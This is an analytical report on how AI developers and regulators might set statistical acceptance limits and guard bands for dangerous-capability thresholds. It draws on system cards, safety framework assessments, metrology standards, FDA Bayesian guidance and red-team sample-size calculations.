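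Failing Claude Opus 4 meant releasing it with more safeguards rather than holding it back. A false fail therefore does less harm than in most of the earlier examples, so a developer can justify a wider guard band. It still does some harm, because filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company chose "a wider safety margin" for its cybersecurity filters, which will therefore keep blocking some harmless requests. That margin applies to the filters, not to the test of whether the model is over a threshold.

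#### From ruling out to judging

When in doubt, Anthropic still treats a model as having reached the lower biological threshold. It released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as an earlier model, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", according to its transparency page.

Anthropic has handled CB-2 differently. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty". It released Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, and kept the biological protections it had used for Fable 5.

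Doubt was enough to put a model in the stricter category in 2025 but not in 2026. The newer practice looks more like simple acceptance, but it could also include a guard band that both models cleared, since "some uncertainty" might mean a 3% or a 40% chance of being over the threshold.

The CB-2 decision matters less in practice than it may seem to. For a model over CB-2, Anthropic's policy is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify specific threats, and share recommendations with policymakers. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further and would probably require security against much more capable thieves, but the company doesn't commit to following them on its own.

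#### What score would have failed?

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but he wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

The November system card, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, contains several numbers that an acceptance limit could have been based on. In one exercise, teams used the model to plan research on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The first result suggests rapid progress towards the threshold, while the second suggests that the threshold is still far away. Setting an acceptance limit beforehand would have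 settled how much each result counted.

The samples are also small. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. If they were a random sample of such experts, the 95% interval for the share who would say so would be 54% to 96%. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes a dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Human studies may be more realistic than automated tests, but they are too expensive to repeat often, which makes their error harder to estimate.

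### A threshold with a number

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does include a number. Under the policy, the threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a major cause.

"Twice as fast" means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold increase overall. At double speed, one year would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase.

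Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic published two findings on this threshold a day apart in November 2026. The first, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, was that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The second, in a filing for the company's stock market listing, was that Anthropic had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

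The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. The second finding resembles a prior based on a trend, like the straight line through five earlier scores that predicted 62 for the next model.

Mowshowitz disagrees with the finding on Mythos 5.2. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. If the limit is 2, an estimate of 1.9 passes under simple acceptance, but with a high specific risk. Suppose the 3 is the top of a 95% interval and the logarithm of the factor follows a normal distribution. Then the chance that the true factor is over 2 is

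1 − Φ(ln(2/1.9) / 0.233) ≈ 41%

where 0.233 is ln(3/1.9) / 1.96, the standard uncertainty of the logarithm. No plausible reading of "rule out" would allow a pass at 41%.

The calculation assumes that METR's factor and Anthropic's threshold measure the same thing, which is doubtful. Anthropic warns in a footnote that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. If faster research leads to a smaller gain in capabilities, the risk is lower than 41%. A numerical limit allows people to debate this, but they still have to decide what to measure.

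### What other developers publish

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, collected the thresholds that developers had published for cybersecurity. Nearly all are descriptions of what a model can do or what might happen as a result:

- OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish.
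- Google's threshold is "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".
- Meta starts from outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a company that follows the best security practices.
- Magic, a smaller developer, has the most numerical threshold. It includes a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover new vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure.

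Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had not specified a threshold.

Magic's factor of ten is a tolerance limit and, like Anthropic's factor of two, is compatible with any acceptance limit. A cautious evaluator might fail a model at an estimated factor of five, and a lenient one might pass it at twelve.

Jackson and colleagues criticise the thresholds for relying on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and for having little connection to evidence. They want thresholds to be quantitative "even while accounting for uncertainty", so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. They propose Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain quantities and update all of them when new evidence about one arrives. In their case study on phishing, an evaluator would combine evidence about how AI changes attackers' behaviour with evidence about the results of their attacks.

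Such a network produces probabilities that depend on the evidence about a given model, so it could provide something like a specific risk even where no single test score exists. The evaluator would still have to decide how high a probability to tolerate.

#### A score for each framework

Hardly any developer has made that decision clearly. SaferAI, a non-profit, assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Some of the criteria were that a company should define the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, turn this tolerance into measurable thresholds for risks and safeguards, and include safety margins.

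Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because their thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion.

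| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies' best existing practices are weakest in risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes tolerances and thresholds. A company could improve its governance mostly by copying its competitors, but it would find few numerical tolerances to copy.

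The scores depend on SaferAI's own view of good risk management, since the criteria follow an earlier proposal that shares an author with the assessment. They reflect companies' written policies rather than their practices. They also predate the third version of Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations that it would follow only if other developers did too.

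The assessors looked for a tolerance for harm. To convert that into a tolerance for false passes, a developer has to estimate how likely a wrongly passed model is to cause the harm. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance that releasing a model leads to a catastrophe, and thinks a model over the limit has a 1% chance of causing one. If models under the limit add no risk, the specific consumer's risk can be at most 0.0001 / 0.01 = 1%. The new model's specific risk of 9.4% would be far too high.

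### Requirements in law

The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. The code requires acceptance criteria for each systemic risk and a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in the assessment. This margin is a guard band, but again its size is not specified and is left to the developer.

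Article 9 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and requires testing against defined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds". Such a threshold may limit only how often the system makes mistakes, which is different from limiting consumer's risk. For example, a rule that a system must be right 95% of the time does not specify how sure the tester must be that the system meets that requirement.

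California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine may discourage developers from stating numbers. If a developer promised a specific risk of at most 2%, a regulator could ask to see the calculation, but it is much harder to prove that an argument wasn't strong.

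### A guard band for an AI system in a mine

At least one study has applied JCGM 106's guarded acceptance to an AI system, though a much smaller one. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate a smartphone in a mine from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. They returned to one of the mines 34 months later with a newer phone and could access only 42 of the 95 original location classes.

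A model should rarely place the phone in one of the 53 classes that are no longer accessible. A model that guessed at random would do so 53/95 ≈ 56% of the time. The researchers treated this as the tolerance limit and set the acceptance limit at half of it, 28%. They trained the same kind of model 299 times, and 95% of the models had a rate below about 20%, so the system passed.

Halving the limit gives a wide guard band, but the halving is a convention and isn't based on measurement uncertainty, so nobody can tell from it how likely a false pass is.

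The second part of the rule concerns precision, which is how often the model is right when it names a location, averaged over locations. The fifth percentile of precision across the repeated trainings had to be at least five times chance, or ten times for a stricter verdict. It was 0.39, above both limits of 0.12 and 0.24.

Platte and colleagues acknowledge that this part has no guard band, because it compares an estimate of the percentile directly with the limit. To be 95% confident that the true fifth percentile is over the limit, one can require every training run to be over it, but this takes at least 59 runs. Each run has a 95% chance of landing above the true fifth percentile, so the chance that all of them do is

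0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

With 58 runs it would be 5.1%, which is just too high. The system also passed this stricter check, because the worst of its 299 runs had a precision of 0.38.

#### Which risk does this rule control?

The precision rule allows at most about 5% of trained models to be below the limit. This also caps the global consumer's risk, but it doesn't cap the specific risk of any one model someone installs on a phone.

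In another configuration in the study, 34 of 77 training runs collapsed and produced useless models, while the others worked to varying degrees. The average score was far above chance, so the configuration would have passed a test of its average score, but the fifth percentile showed the problem. Someone who deployed one of these models without testing it would have had a 44% chance of getting a useless one. But all the collapsed models had the same score, close to zero, so a single test of the chosen model would have shown whether it had collapsed.

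The fifth percentile can also miss rare failures. In a third configuration, 8 of 282 runs (2.8%) were much worse than the rest, but they were too few to affect the percentile.

The variation between repeated trainings reflects only the randomness of training. All the runs in a campaign used the same division of the data, and only two people carried the phones in each mine, so Platte and colleagues make "no population inference" beyond that. The choice of locations mattered more. When they resampled the 42 classes, the 95% interval for precision ran from 0.33 to 0.48, which is much wider than the spread between runs but still above the stricter limit.

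The 59 training runs would take about 22 hours on one graphics processor. A frontier developer can't train its model 59 times to see how the results vary, so it can only repeat the tests on the one model it has.

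## Which risk to control for a single frontier model

How small a risk has to be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Count the cost of a false fail as 1 unit, and suppose that a false pass costs L units. If R is the probability that a model is over the limit, given its score, then passing the model costs L × R on average and failing it costs 1 − R. Passing is right if

L × R ≤ 1 − R, which means R ≤ 1/(1 + L)

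If a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false fail, a model should pass only if its specific risk is at most 1/101, or about 1%. In the running example, this puts the acceptance limit just under 55.5. The new model scored 59 and has a specific risk of 9.4%. If a false fail counts as one unit of harm, passing the model would therefore cause 9.4 units on average, and failing it 0.9.

| Cost of a false pass, in false fails | Highest specific risk for a pass | Highest passing score | Share of all models that fail |
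|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 63.6 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 58.9 | 6.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 55.4 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 52.8 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 50.6 | 46% |

Nobody knows L exactly for a dangerous capability, but a rough figure is still useful because two people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten would set acceptance limits only two to five points apart. One can also work backwards from a decision to the values of L that would justify it. Releasing the new model makes sense only if a false pass is less than 9.6 times as bad as a false fail.

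L is also higher if the developer only has to add safeguards to a model that fails than if it has to cancel the release.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derive the same rule for manufacturers approving a production process. Their version omits the prior, so each L corresponds to a guard band of a fixed number of standard uncertainties. For L = 100 that number is 2.33, which would put the acceptance limit in the example at 53.

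An existing rule therefore implies a value of L. Without a prior, simple acceptance implies that the two errors are equally bad, and the 95% default in ISO 14253-1 implies that a false pass is 19 times as bad as a false fail. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes guard bands as "implicit approximations" to limits based on costs.

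The rule assumes that every false pass causes the same loss. If the loss grows with capability, the expected loss from passing the model replaces L × R. The new model's true capability exceeds 60 by 0.11 points on average, counting the excess as zero whenever capability is below 60. If each point over the limit causes 10 units of loss, the expected loss is about 1.1 units from passing the model and 0.9 from failing it, so the model narrowly fails.

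### The lowest average cost

The same rule follows for a regulator responsible for many models, even if it cares more about the average loss over all of them than about any single decision. Caring about the average is therefore not a reason to control the global risk instead.

Let d(s) be 1 if a rule passes models with score s, and 0 if it fails them. As before, h₀(s) is the density of scores among all models and R(s) is the probability that a model with score s is over the limit. The average cost is

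∫ h₀(s) [d(s) L R(s) + (1 − d(s)) (1 − R(s))] ds

At each score, the expression in square brackets equals L R(s) if the rule passes the model and 1 − R(s) if it fails the model. The choice at one score doesn't affect the expression at any other, and h₀(s) is never negative, so the integral is smallest if the rule makes the choice with the smaller value at every score. The rule therefore passes a model exactly when R(s) ≤ 1/(1 + L). The number of models with a given score affects how much the right choice reduces the integral, but not which choice is right.

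The integral also equals L times the global consumer's risk, plus the global producer's risk. The table compares several rules on this basis, with L = 100 and figures given per 10,000 models.

| Rule | False passes | False fails | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific risk at most 1/101 (limit 55.4) | 6 | 1,529 | 2,100 |
| Specific risk at most 2% (limit 56.4) | 12 | 1,140 | 2,300 |
| Simple acceptance (limit 60) | 68 | 272 | 7,100 |
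| Fail every model | 0 | 9,772 | 9,800 |
| Global risk at most 2% (limit 65.9) | 200 | 5 | 20,000 |
| Pass every model | 228 | 0 | 22,800 |

With these costs, a 2% cap on the global risk is about twice as expensive as failing every model without testing it.

The proof requires the total loss to be the sum of the losses from separate mistakes. If three dangerous models at once would do more than three times the harm of one, the decisions are no longer independent, and the regulator also has to consider errors that the tests share.

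### What a cap on the global risk implies

Suppose a regulator caps the global consumer's risk at some level α and, within that cap, wants to fail as few conforming models as possible. One can solve this by putting a price of μ false fails on each false pass and minimising the total. That is the previous problem with μ in place of L, so the best rule passes a model if

R(s) ≤ 1/(1 + μ)

The regulator then adjusts μ until the global risk is exactly α. No other rule that keeps the global risk at or below α can have fewer false fails. If one did, its total at this μ would be lower than the minimum.

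So a regulator who caps the global risk also implicitly sets a cut-off on the specific risk. But that cut-off depends on α, the test and the population, not on the harm of a false pass. With a 2% cap and the usual test, different populations give very different cut-offs.

| Average of comparable models | Acceptance limit | Specific risk at that limit | Implied cost of a false pass, in false fails |
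|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | None, every model passes | – | 0 |
| 50 | 65.9 | 74% | 0.3 |
| 58 | 57.4 | 17% | 5 |

If comparable models average 49, only 1.4% of them are over the limit, so the regulator can meet the cap without testing anything. Even a model that scored 80 would pass. A dangerous model would do the same harm in all three cases, but the regulator would be acting as if that harm were zero, a third of the harm from a false fail, or five times the harm from a false fail.

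Statisticians have proved similar results for caps on the false discovery rate. *AdaPT* (2016) shows that the best rule is then a cut-off on the local false discovery rate, the counterpart of the specific risk, at

(1 + λα)/(1 + λ)

where λ plays the role of the price μ. This cut-off is always higher than α. *Inference with approximate local false discovery rates* (2022) has a short proof of the same formula.

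The cut-off above is best if one caps the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. *Large-scale Multiple Testing* (Nie and Wu, 2023) shows that if one instead caps the expected share of discoveries that are false, the best decision about one hypothesis can depend on the results for all the others. When the evidence is very weak, the best rule may even be to choose at random between accepting everything and accepting nothing. The average false share then meets the cap, although the share is zero on some occasions and far above the cap on others.

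Nie and Wu note that such random rules are unattractive in practice, where people usually run a set of tests only once. The fixed cut-off becomes optimal again if the false share must stay under the cap with high probability, not just on average.

### One decision about one model

Someone deciding whether to release a model already has its score, which is the most relevant evidence. The global risk leaves this evidence out because it averages over scores that the model might have got but didn't. For decisions that can affect health, life or the environment, Rossi and Crenna recommend explicitly evaluating the risk of deciding wrongly instead of using an on-off criterion.

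The specific risk and the global risk depend on the same prior, and a more precise test reduces this dependence much less for the global risk than for the specific risk. Doubts about the prior are therefore a good reason to report a range for the specific risk, but not to switch to the global risk.

A second argument is that a false pass may be irreversible, since a developer cannot recall copies of a model's weights after publishing them. On its own, this is only a reason for L to be large. A regulator could respond by lowering the cap on the global risk to 0.06%, which also gives an acceptance limit of 55.4 in the running example.

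However, that figure works only for the population it came from. If comparable models averaged 45, about 0.13% of them would be over the limit, and a cap of 0.06% would let almost half of those pass. A 1% cap on the specific risk means the same thing when the population changes, although someone still has to update the prior.

 

A third argument is that safe models don't make a dangerous one any safer, just as other people's good voltmeters don't help the owner of a bad one. A cap on global risk limits only the average across models, so a regulator could accept a riskier model that scores 65 if enough others score 45.

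The public is exposed to the risk from every release, and small risks add up. A cap on the risk of each release doesn't limit the total, so a regulator who worries about the total has to lower the cap as the number of releases grows.

### One rule for many developers

A regulator has to publish a rule before any results exist, and can calculate the global risk at that stage. Göb and colleagues likewise consider the specific risks of JCGM 106 unhelpful for designing an inspection, because no value has been measured yet.

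This is true of the risk at any one score, but a regulator can still publish a cap on specific risk that applies to every score. If the prior is agreed and the test error is known, the regulator can convert a 1% cap into a maximum score of 55.4 before anyone tests a model.

Fairness is a harder problem for the specific risk. Suppose one developer's earlier models averaged 50 and another's averaged 58. For L = 100, their acceptance limits are 55.4 and 52.6, so a model that scores 54 passes if it comes from the first developer and fails if it comes from the second. The second developer could reasonably complain that the regulator is punishing it for its older models.

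Under a common limit of 55.4, two models with the same score could have different risks. A model right at the limit would have a specific risk of 1% if it came from the first developer and 6.6% if it came from the second. A regulator who sets one prior for all developers accepts some of this inequality in exchange for a rule that developers can predict. Predictability may justify a common prior, but the regulator can still combine that prior with a cap on the specific risk.

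### Error rates that need no prior

One reason to control the miss rate is that the developer has a conflict of interest. It knows more about its model than the regulator does and benefits from a prior that makes the model look safe. The miss rate, here the chance that a model with a true capability of 62 passes a given test, doesn't depend on a prior, so the developer can't change it by choosing a favorable one.

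The overall miss rate requires a prior because it depends on how far over the limit the population's models are. To avoid the prior, the regulator has to name a specific capability level. Göb and colleagues report that inspection standards do this, usually by capping the chance of accepting a particularly bad batch at 5% or 10%.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar choice when a drug company wants to use a prior in a clinical trial. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, describes three ways to decide how strong the evidence must be:

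- Limit the chance that a trial of an ineffective drug succeeds, typically to 2.5%. This corresponds to a cap on the miss rate.
- Read the posterior directly. If a drug has a 98% probability of being effective, the agency considers whether a 2% chance of ineffectiveness is small enough. This corresponds to a cap on the specific risk.
- Minimise the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and turning down effective ones. This corresponds to the cost rule.

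So far, drug companies have mostly used the first. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that most of the successful submissions that used a prior adjusted it to keep the error rate under control, and it identifies no approved submission that relied only on the posterior.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for caution. It models a regulator with no prior information about a product and a company that knows the product's quality. The company decides whether to pay for a trial. This decision depends on the regulator's approval rule, so the rule affects which products the regulator sees.

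For example, suppose that testing a model costs a developer 1 unit and a release is worth 10. A model at 62 has a 25% chance of passing under simple acceptance, so a test is worth 2.5 units on average and the developer will run it. With a limit of 55.4, the chance falls to 1.5% and a test is worth 0.15 units, so the developer won't run it. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) treats this deterrent effect as part of what makes a threshold good.

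A global risk calculated from earlier models may therefore be wrong as soon as the regulator publishes the rule. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that the actual error rate also depends on companies' private information and their attitude to risk. The chance that a model at 62 passes does not depend on which companies apply. Publishing the rule affects the global risk less if the law requires developers to test every model, but they can still choose which models to build.

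The miss rate doesn't give the probability that a passed model is dangerous. If a regulator applied the FDA's 2.5% to a model exactly at the threshold, the acceptance limit would be 54.1. A model with that score has a specific risk of 0.3% if comparable models average 50, 3% if they average 58 and 7% if they average 62. A regulator who refuses to use a prior can't distinguish these cases, although the last is more than 20 times as risky as the first.

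There are also ways to keep an interested party from choosing its own prior. The FDA expects companies to specify and justify the prior before the trial, in more detail if it borrows outside data. It also suggests that they decide how to borrow from other trials before seeing those trials' results. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) summarises the message to companies as permission to use Bayesian methods, with an obligation to justify each design. In 2022, the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a recurring gut infection, after a trial that borrowed an earlier trial's results in this way.

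### Using the targets together

Göb and colleagues regard miss rates and specific risks as complementary. A regulator could likewise set a requirement for the test and another for each release, and check the results later:

1. The test must pass a model with a true capability of 62 at most 5% of the time.
2. Each released model must have a specific risk of at most 1%, under a prior that the regulator approved before the test.
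3. An independent body must later retest a sample of models and compare the results with the stated risks.

In the running example, the first requirement puts the acceptance limit at 57.1 and the second puts it at 55.4, so the second sets the limit. The first becomes important if a developer has an optimistic prior and an imprecise test. Suppose the developer persuades the regulator that comparable models average 45, and uses a test with a standard uncertainty of 10 points. The prior then has 80% of the weight, and a model can score up to 67.9 with a specific risk under 1%. A model whose true score is 62 would pass 72% of the time.

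The first requirement would lower the acceptance limit for this test to 45.6, and nearly half of comparable models would fail. If the developer went back to the test with a standard uncertainty of 3 points, the limit would be 57.1 and only about 2% would fail. The requirement therefore gives the developer a strong reason to improve the test, which a cap on the specific risk alone would not do.

The regulator should also check what happens if the approved prior is wrong. The FDA recommends simulating a trial under several plausible priors, including pessimistic ones, while keeping the analysis the same. With a limit of 55.4, about 0.07% of passed models are over the threshold if comparable models average 50, as the prior assumes, but 1.7% are if they average 58. A regulator who finds 1.7% unacceptable should lower the limit in advance.

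The test can have more outcomes than pass or fail. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, a contract caps the company's reward according to the strength of its evidence, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes a drug regulator that decides how widely a company may market a treatment. An AI regulator could allow a release to a few hundred vetted users at a specific risk of 5% and require 1% for a general release. L would be lower for the limited release because fewer people could misuse the model, so a false pass would do less harm.

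### Checking stated risks afterwards

JCGM 106, in OIML's reprint, requires a much more accurate second measurement to count false passes, so an audit needs one. For an AI model, this could be a test a year later with better tools, more computing power and evidence of how people have used the model.

The simplest check compares the average stated risk with the share of models that turned out to be over the limit. Dawid calls this overall calibration and considers it a minimal sanity check. An evaluator who ignored every score and always reported the population's 2.3% would pass it. Comparing models with similar stated risks is a better check, but it splits an already small number of models into smaller groups.

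Even the simple check has little power. Suppose a developer states a risk of 1% for each of 20 releases, with independent errors, and an auditor knows which models were over the limit.

| Models found over the limit | Probability if the risk is 1% | Probability if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
| One | 17% | 38% |
| Two or more | 1.7% | 26% |

Finding no false passes is only 2.3 times as likely if the developer's stated risk is correct as it is if the true risk is five times higher. Two or more false passes would be strong evidence against the stated risk, but by then at least two dangerous models would already be in use. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, the auditor would have to find no false passes in 299 releases, which would take about 60 years at five releases a year.

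An auditor can learn more by comparing the developer's capability estimates with retest results than by counting false passes. If the original test understated every model by 3 points, the developer's estimates would be too low by about 2.2 points on average. With a precise retest of ten models, including some that failed, the standard uncertainty of the average difference would be about 0.8 points, so the bias would probably be visible. This assumes that the prior was right and that the retest doesn't have the same flaw. None of the ten models needs to be over the limit, so the auditor might discover the problem before a dangerous model passes.

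### What a stated risk costs in testing

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much testing is needed to keep the risk low when the test counts these outputs. Kaur compares two possibilities: the model is unsafe and produces harmful outputs in a fraction p of trials, or it is acceptable and produces them half as often.

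Kaur's rule is to release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to L, which is the same as R ≤ 1/(1 + L). Each harmless output multiplies the odds by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2). Starting from even odds, with L = 100, the developer therefore needs n harmless outputs in a row, where

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≤ 1/100

The table gives Kaur's results for even odds. The last column repeats the calculation with the running example's prior, in which 2.3% of models are over the limit.

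| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Clean trials needed, even odds | Clean trials needed, 2.3% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 168 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 1,689 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 16,899 |

A harmless output is weaker evidence that a model is safe when the harm is rarer, because even an unsafe model would usually produce one. The optimistic prior cuts the necessary testing by more than four-fifths, which gives developers another reason to argue for such a prior.

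These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- An acceptable model is half as harmful as an unsafe one. For an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, 509 trials would be enough if it were a tenth as harmful, but about 4,560 would be necessary if it were nine-tenths as harmful.
- The trials are nearly independent. If the prompts come in groups of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 915 independent trials correspond to roughly 1,740 prompts.
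- The rule for scoring an output as harmful stays fixed. A stricter rule counts more outputs as harmful and so changes p.
- None of the trials produces a harmful output.

The last assumption is very demanding. A model with an acceptable rate of 1 in 200 has only about a 1% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 915 trials, so a developer who required this would fail almost every acceptable model. A more practical test would allow some harmful outputs and use more trials. With 3,000 trials and at most 15 harmful outputs, the odds would still fall below 1 to 100, and an acceptable model would have a 57% chance of passing.

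Kaur also calculates that 299 trials are enough to keep the chance of a clean result below 5% for a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100. Capping this miss rate takes only a third as many trials as capping the specific risk. But if the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, it would still have an 18% chance of being unsafe after 299 clean trials.

Better tests can reduce these numbers far more than longer tests can. Kaur describes an expert campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Each failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, so three independent failures are enough for L = 100. The percentages are illustrative, and a developer needs a model known to have the dangerous capability to measure the first one. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their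 procedures succeed against them.
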